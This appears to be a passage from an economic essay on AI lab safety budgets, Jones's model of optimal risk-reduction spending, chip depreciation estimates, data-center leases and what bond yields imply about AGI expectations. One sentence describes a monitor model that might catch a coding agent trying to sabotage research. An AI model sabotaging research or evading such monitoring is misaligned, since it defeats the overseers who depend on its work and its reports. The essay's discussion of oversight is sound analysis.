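| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 11 | 20 | 8 | Funded fellowships (total not given); usually $1,000 in free model use |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 12 | 9 | 5 | $7.5 million grant; up to $1,000 in free model use |
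| Google DeepMind | C | D | 11 | 9 | 7 | $5–15 million a year |
| Meta | D+ | F | 5 | 1 | 3 | None found |
| xAI | F | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor measure of its safety spending, because one paper may take a weekend and another a year, and companies keep some of their safety work secret. Still, OpenAI published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2024, while its compute more than tripled. Anthropic published nearly twice as many in 2025 as in 2024.

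OpenAI's $7.5 million went to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so the grant equals less than two hours of its spending. The figure for Google DeepMind comes from a grants directory rather than from the company.

Two much larger sums might also pay for safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls "AI resilience". If a tenth of that went to AI resilience, it would be more than 300 times the Alignment Project grant. Anthropic has recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. It is unclear how much of either sum will reach research on controlling AI, or when.

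There are no reliable public figures comparing what AI companies pay safety researchers with what they pay the researchers who make their models more capable. The figures for Anthropic are averages across all its staff. A comparison might show how much a company values each group, but a pay gap would be hard to interpret. Capability researchers may earn more simply because they direct more compute, however worried the company's leaders are about AI.

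### Safety work that also sells

If a company did publish a safety budget, it would have to decide whether to count work that also helps its business. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is one of OpenAI's methods for aligning its models with human wishes, but it also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons makes a disaster less likely, protects the company from lawsuits and reassures business customers.

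The Future of Life Institute tried to address this by asking companies to separate immediate product safety, such as filters and protection against users who try to trick a model, from long-term research. Z.ai's ten or more people work on immediate product safety. Even long-term safety research is hard to separate from commercial work. OpenAI uses one of its strongest reasoning models to monitor the AI agents that write code inside the company. It might catch an agent trying to sabotage research, but it might also catch one that has misunderstood its instructions, and that would be worth paying for anyway. An AI that could do alignment research on its own could probably also do much of the research that makes models more capable.

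The best measure of safety spending would count only what a company spends because it thinks AI is dangerous, beyond what it would spend anyway to sell a reliable product. No accounting system records that amount, and a company could report a large safety budget by relabeling work it was already doing. Grants to outside researchers come closest, since they add little to the company's products, though they also earn the company goodwill.

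### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

To call a budget small, one needs some idea of the right amount. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate it for society as a whole. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people choose between consuming more today and lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of it. This gives:

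*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, and *δ* is the risk itself. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right side is:

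0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

That is about 1.8% of GDP. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so the formula implies spending about $550 billion a year.

In the main case of Jones's full model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People care only about their own lives, not about future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

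These answers look too high given the model's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 60% of a year's GDP. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. Counting the cost for all ten years has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. The table shows the solutions to the model's main equation with one year of cost and with ten.

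| Extinction risk with no safety spending | Best share of GDP, cost counted as in the draft | Best share of GDP, cost counted for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

After this correction, selfish people should spend nothing on reducing a 1% risk, and spending makes sense only when the risk is above about 2.4%. If they also cared about one future generation as large as today's population, they should spend about 5% of GDP on reducing a 1% risk. The quick formula's estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

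Jones's conclusion therefore holds for people who think AI is very dangerous. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is still 8.3% of GDP, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future.

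No AI company could pay anything like that. OpenAI's entire research and development budget for 2025 was about 0.06% of US GDP. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind grants in the table above come to at most $22.5 million in a year, or about 0.00007% of GDP. If the surveyed researchers are right about the danger, society is spending far too little, but we can't infer from that how much any one company should pay.

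### Whether a small budget shows disbelief

A company bears the full cost of its safety research but gets very little of the benefit. Suppose a project cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the project is worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. Extinction would also wipe out OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, so the project is worth only $1.25 million to its investors as investors. A company run purely for their financial benefit would pay about 1/2,700 of what the project is worth to the country. It might spend almost nothing on preventing extinction even if its managers believed their warnings.

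That is a good defense of the forecasts, but it is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they exist to benefit humanity. Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its founders will hold enough votes to stop shareholders from demanding a smaller safety budget. If such a company spent very little on safety, that would more naturally suggest that it cares less about other people than it claims than that it expects AGI later than it claims.

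A lab's leaders may also expect AGI soon but worry about it less than their company's warnings suggest. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety. According to Tech Brew, he promised only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Leaders with that attitude might spend little on safety even if they expected AGI within a year.

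Companies can also argue that money isn't the main limit, because good safety researchers and promising projects are scarce. This is partly true, since new researchers need to learn from experienced ones, and a lab can't double its experienced staff in a year. But a shortage of projects doesn't explain what happened to the Superalignment team, which had work it wanted to do and asked for the chips it needed.

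It also doesn't explain why outside researchers get so little. OpenAI and Anthropic usually offer them no more than about $1,000 in free use of their models. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using that much in less than two days. A grant program of $100 million a year would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of the cash and credit it had in September 2026. The program might waste some money on weak projects, but that loss would be small compared with the dangers Amodei describes.

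The reply about competition is more persuasive. A lab that diverts chips from its next model, or delays that model for more testing, may lose customers and staff to a less careful rival. Jones described this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab decides that slowing down alone would achieve nothing and that it might be safer than its rivals if it keeps competing.

Changes to the labs' safety policies fit this account. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its safety measures. In its 2026 policy it dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing that the danger depends on what several developers do. Google DeepMind's policy once said the company "would put on hold" a model it couldn't make safe. The next version mentioned a pause only as a possibility, and the latest contains no commitment to pause. Meta replaced its rule to stop at the most dangerous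 level with one that lets it continue with safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

A pause could easily cost a lab more than all its safety research, so these changes matter more than a few million dollars in grants. The changes are still compatible with believing that AGI is near. A lab that expects AGI within two years has more to lose from a six-month pause than one that expects it in twenty, as long as it thinks its rivals will keep going.

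But a lab that spends too little on safety only because of its rivals should welcome rules that apply to all of them. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The five big technology companies' capital spending is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. If about 60% of that went to servers, a 1% tax on the servers would raise about $4.5 billion, roughly 200 times the known grants from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The tax would take the same share of every company's server spending, so none would fall behind the others.

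The labs' record on such rules is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis have said they would support a slowdown or pause under the right conditions. The Future of Life Institute calls those conditions demanding because companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. It also judges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI make reassuring public statements about safety that don't match their positions on legislation. A lab that opposes a particular law isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, since the law may be badly written, but it would be hard for a lab to keep blaming competition if it opposed every workable rule.

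A company may also plan to spend most of its safety money later. If AI will soon be able to do alignment research, it could make sense to wait until the same amount of compute produces much more research. This was close to Superalignment's plan, and under the third reading of the 20% pledge, most of the compute would have arrived in the final year. Waiting is risky, though, because the company would have to trust the AI that does the research. It would also have to give up chips just when they were most valuable for other work, and OpenAI refused to make a much smaller sacrifice in 2023 and 2024.

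Outsiders could check such a plan if companies published annually the share of their compute and technical staff assigned to long-term safety research. Rivals would learn very little from a single percentage. If a company considered even that too sensitive, it could let an outside evaluator confirm the figure, as Anthropic let METR examine confidential data on the pace of its research. The share may be low because researchers are scarce and rivals are aggressive, but that wouldn't explain why a company kept it secret.

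## Chip lifetimes, long leases and interest rates

AI companies can keep their safety budgets secret, but the large listed companies that buy most of the chips have to disclose how long they expect the chips to last. Their reported profits depend on this estimate, which is a forecast about technology. Investors also make forecasts when they decide what return they need from a data center or a government bond.

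### How long a chip lasts on paper

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over their expected useful life instead of subtracting the whole price from that year's profit. Accountants call this depreciation. If a company buys $60 billion of chips, it records a cost of $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, or $15 billion a year if it expects them to last four. Assuming the longer life raises profit by $5 billion in each of the first four years and lowers it by $10 billion in each of the fifth and sixth years.

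Most large buyers have lengthened their estimates since 2022. The table's figures for Microsoft and Oracle come from The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), those for Google from SiliconANGLE (2025), and those for Amazon and Meta from company filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and a companion page.

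| Company | Old server life in years | New server life in years | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 | 6 | 2022 |
| Google | 3 or 4 | 6 | By 2023 |
| Oracle | 4 | 5 | 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 | 6 | January 2024 |
| Amazon (some equipment) | 6 | 5 | January 2025 |
| Meta (most equipment) | 4 to 5 | 5.5 | January 2025 |

In January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its equipment would last because it said technology was changing faster, particularly in AI. Its depreciation for the year rose by $1.4 billion. Meta lengthened its estimate that same month, which cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs.

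These estimates matter more as the companies buy more chips. Depreciation at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose from 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the estimates are far too long. According to National Law Review, he believes that companies replace this hardware every two to three years, and that the big cloud companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, or a quarter of the latest annual operating profits of Microsoft and Meta combined. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years because they find them useful for that long.

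The chips rarely wear out. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an old Nvidia chip, nine years after Nvidia launched it. One research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of its H100s a year. But Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, so spreading its cost evenly makes profits look too high at first.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that a chip can be obsolete while it still runs, if rivals can do the same work much more cheaply on newer ones. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, still finds a life of five or six years reasonable. Companies use their chips differently, and one that assumes too long a life has to correct it later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million for retiring equipment early.

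### What AGI would do to an old chip

Fast progress in AI could make old chips either worthless or more valuable. Suppose an old chip can run a model that does $50 of office work an hour, and a new chip that costs the same can do $150. If there aren't enough chips for all the work worth doing, the owner will keep the old one running until it breaks. If new chips are plentiful, the price of the work will fall, and the old chip may no longer earn enough to pay for its electricity.

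In early 2026, chips were so scarce that labs were paying high rents even for old H100s. But chip factories can expand, and AGI might help design better chips, so scarcity in 2026 is not good evidence of scarcity in 2030.

We can't infer from Amazon's and Meta's changes which company expects faster progress, because AGI could make old chips obsolete or make every working chip valuable. In the first case, Amazon's shorter estimate of chip lifetimes suggests the earlier AGI date, and in the second, Meta's longer estimate does. The companies also have ordinary reasons to differ. Meta can move an old chip to ranking advertisements, while Amazon has to rent it to customers who might prefer a new one.

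### Leases that outlast the chips

Buildings last much longer than chips. In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was extending the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years. US accounting rules treat a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of a building's remaining life, and companies commonly draw the line at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so Microsoft will leave more of its leases out of capital spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the change lowered Microsoft's capital spending forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, though the company planned to invest just as much as before.

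At the end of June, Microsoft had $329.1 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun, according to the newsletter post *Microsoft*. That was 67% more than three months earlier, and some start as late as its 2033 fiscal year. A 15-year lease lasts through about three generations of chips, so a company that signs one is betting that somebody will want the space and power, whatever chips and models they use. That bet could pay off whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never. The same is true of Anthropic's commitments that run to 2045.

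### The profit that would repay the spending

For the build-out to pay, its owners must recover the value their equipment loses each year and also earn a return on the money they have tied up in it. The model that Wachter and Wachter built to infer managers' beliefs gives an estimate of the total. After the jump in productivity, the five big technology companies own $1,669 billion of capital. It loses 25% of its value a year, which corresponds roughly to a four-year life, and investors require a 15% return. The annual gross profit, before depreciation but after costs such as electricity and staff, must then be:

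$1,669 billion × (0.25 + 0.15) = about $668 billion

This is probably too low. In the model, the companies do most of their building at the start of 2024, but they are actually spending much more in 2026 and 2027, so less of their equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding each year's spending and subtracting a quarter of the existing stock gives a stock of about $2,160 billion at that point, which would have to earn $864 billion a year. The table shows the results under other assumptions, again treating all of the companies' 2022 spending as replacement for worn-out equipment.

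| Value lost per year | Capital at end of 2027 | Gross profit needed for a 10% return | Gross profit needed for a 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (about six years) | $2,560 billion | $683 billion | $811 billion |
| 25% (about four years) | $2,160 billion | $756 billion | $864 billion |
| 33% (about three years) | $1,920 billion | $832 billion | $928 billion |

Halving the chips' life raises the required profit by only 14% to 22%, because shorter-lived equipment also leaves less capital to earn a return on. So even if Burry is right, the companies' problem in 2028 would not be far worse. It would grow after 2028, because they would have to replace the equipment sooner.

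Some of this profit can come from businesses other than AI. The companies already had about $620 billion of capital in 2022, which needed to earn $248 billion a year on the same terms, mostly from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. The capital added since then must therefore earn about $616 billion a year.

Current AI revenue is far below that. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and OpenAI expected $36 billion for the year, totaling $117 billion. Data center owners keep only part of this as profit. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter, and AWS kept 57 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit before depreciation in early 2026. At those rates, the owners would make about $39 billion of gross profit from the labs' revenue. If the labs were the only customers, they would need about $1.9 trillion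 of revenue, which is close to what Amodei predicts before 2030.

But Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in annual cloud revenue came from customers other than the developers of frontier models. At AWS's margin, a gross profit of $616 billion would require about $1.1 trillion of extra cloud revenue. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud business had combined annualized revenue of roughly $510 billion in 2026, about 40% more than a year before. If they kept growing at that rate, they would add $1.1 trillion in annual revenue by early 2030.

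A market without AGI would therefore be enough if it were very large and customers arrived quickly. This estimate is a little too pessimistic because it ignores cloud growth between 2022 and 2026 and what AI adds to advertising profits. But it also assumes that the companies stop buying chips in 2027, which is too optimistic, because they will keep buying chips that have to earn a return as well. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further breakthroughs, AI grows from about 3% of the economy before the boom to 8% by 2030.

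In their model, if managers expected no more breakthroughs, they would spend about $417 billion in 2028, only enough to replace worn-out equipment. If they saw a 50% chance of another jump in productivity the following year, they would invest $1,715 billion. Real companies can't change course that quickly, but if spending kept climbing well past the $1,090 billion projected for 2027, an ordinary market would be a much less convincing explanation.

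### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Bond investors have much less reason than AI companies to exaggerate. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether they expected it to enrich people or kill them. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now. People who expect to die have no reason to save. Either way, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. The usual formula is:

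*r* = *ρ* + *σ* × *g* + *m*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *σ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. The last term, *m*, is the yearly probability of extinction.

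Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and growth is 2%, with no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% in five years, the rate would be 3% for the first five years and 31% for the next five, so a ten-year bond would yield 17%. The table shows the ten-year yield if investors are less certain.

| Probability of the jump in five years | Growth rises to 10% | Growth rises to 30% |
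|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 7.0% | 17.0% |

Yields rise slowly at first because the bond keeps its full value if the jump doesn't happen. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point to any of these figures.

Actual yields are much lower than a confident forecast of AGI would imply. In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. If investors were sure that growth would jump to 30% in 2031, those bonds would yield about 26%. Chow and colleagues concluded from similarly low rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

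A low yield doesn't rule out a substantial chance of AGI, though, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI. If it would have been 2%, a 30-year yield of 2.7% is consistent with about a 19% chance of the jump to 30% growth. If it would have been 2.7% or more, the same yield implies no chance of the jump. The rate without AI depends on *ρ* and *σ*, which are guesses, and raising *σ* alone from 1 to 2 would raise that rate from 3% to 5%.

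Economists have also questioned whether faster growth has to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brings new products, for example, money may stay valuable to people as they get richer, because they will want to buy things that don't exist yet.

In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, as Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports. In that model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. Everyone else may expect to consume less, so they want to save more in safe bonds. Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with so much uncertainty that people save as a precaution and the safe rate rises by only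 half a percentage point.

These models greatly weaken the argument that low interest rates show investors don't expect AGI. Some investors already think AI could lower rates. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, has written that it may do so in the medium term even if it raises growth later.

### How bonds react to new models

Measuring how yields change when AI news arrives avoids guessing what they would otherwise be. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using the release dates of major AI models. Their first version covered 15 dates from five labs, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

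Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula predicts the opposite if new models make investors expect faster growth. MIT Sloan's summary reports that bond prices fell, but falling yields mean that prices rose.

To test whether the drop could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

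They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier, but didn't change significantly around the other 13, where the date moved later. This makes coincidence less likely, since unrelated economic news would have had to arrive mostly alongside the encouraging releases.

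One reason to doubt the result is that OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping any one release date makes little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three can make the result statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi also found no consistent reaction in Nvidia's share price, which is odd if the releases carried major news about AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found almost no overall effect because yields rose around releases of openly downloadable models. Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of such models, so the disagreement probably depends on which releases count as major.

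Even if the drop in yields is real, its meaning is unclear. With *σ* at 2, the simple model implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would add up to 1.47 points, most of a normal growth rate of 2%. It is hard to believe that better chatbots made investors expect so much less growth.

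Maresca's account of shifting wealth is more plausible. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI speeds up growth, the US government will find it easier to repay its debts, so its bonds become safer and yields fall. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if the bonds had become safer. Their study is decent evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI.

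### If investors and labs disagree

Stock investors seem more optimistic than a simple reading of bond yields would suggest. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends of only 1.06% of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that shareholders want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference, which would be extraordinary over the long run. If shareholders were content with 6%, dividends would have to grow by about 5% a year. This calculation leaves out the money that many companies also return by buying back their own shares.

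Stock and bond prices reflect the beliefs of pension funds, banks, governments and other investors, not those of the labs. Most of these investors have never seen an unreleased model, so if they expect AGI later than the labs do, the labs may know more. Investors may also be right to discount forecasts from companies that need their money.

Investors who share the labs' AGI forecasts may also have little reason to bet on them. Someone who expects AGI to push up interest rates sharply can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet would pay off when everyone is already rich, or not at all if AGI kills everyone. Bond prices might therefore stay high even if many investors expected AGI.

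A lab that expects AGI sooner than its lenders do should want to borrow for as long as possible at a fixed rate. Suppose it borrowed $100 billion for ten years at 3% after inflation and repaid about $135 billion at the end. If growth jumped to 30% after five years, that repayment would be worth only about $25 billion in today's terms. A long lease at a fixed rent offers a similar advantage. But labs pay much more than 3% to borrow, and they could go bankrupt before AGI arrives. A company that expected only a booming cloud market would also want to fix its rent for 15 years.
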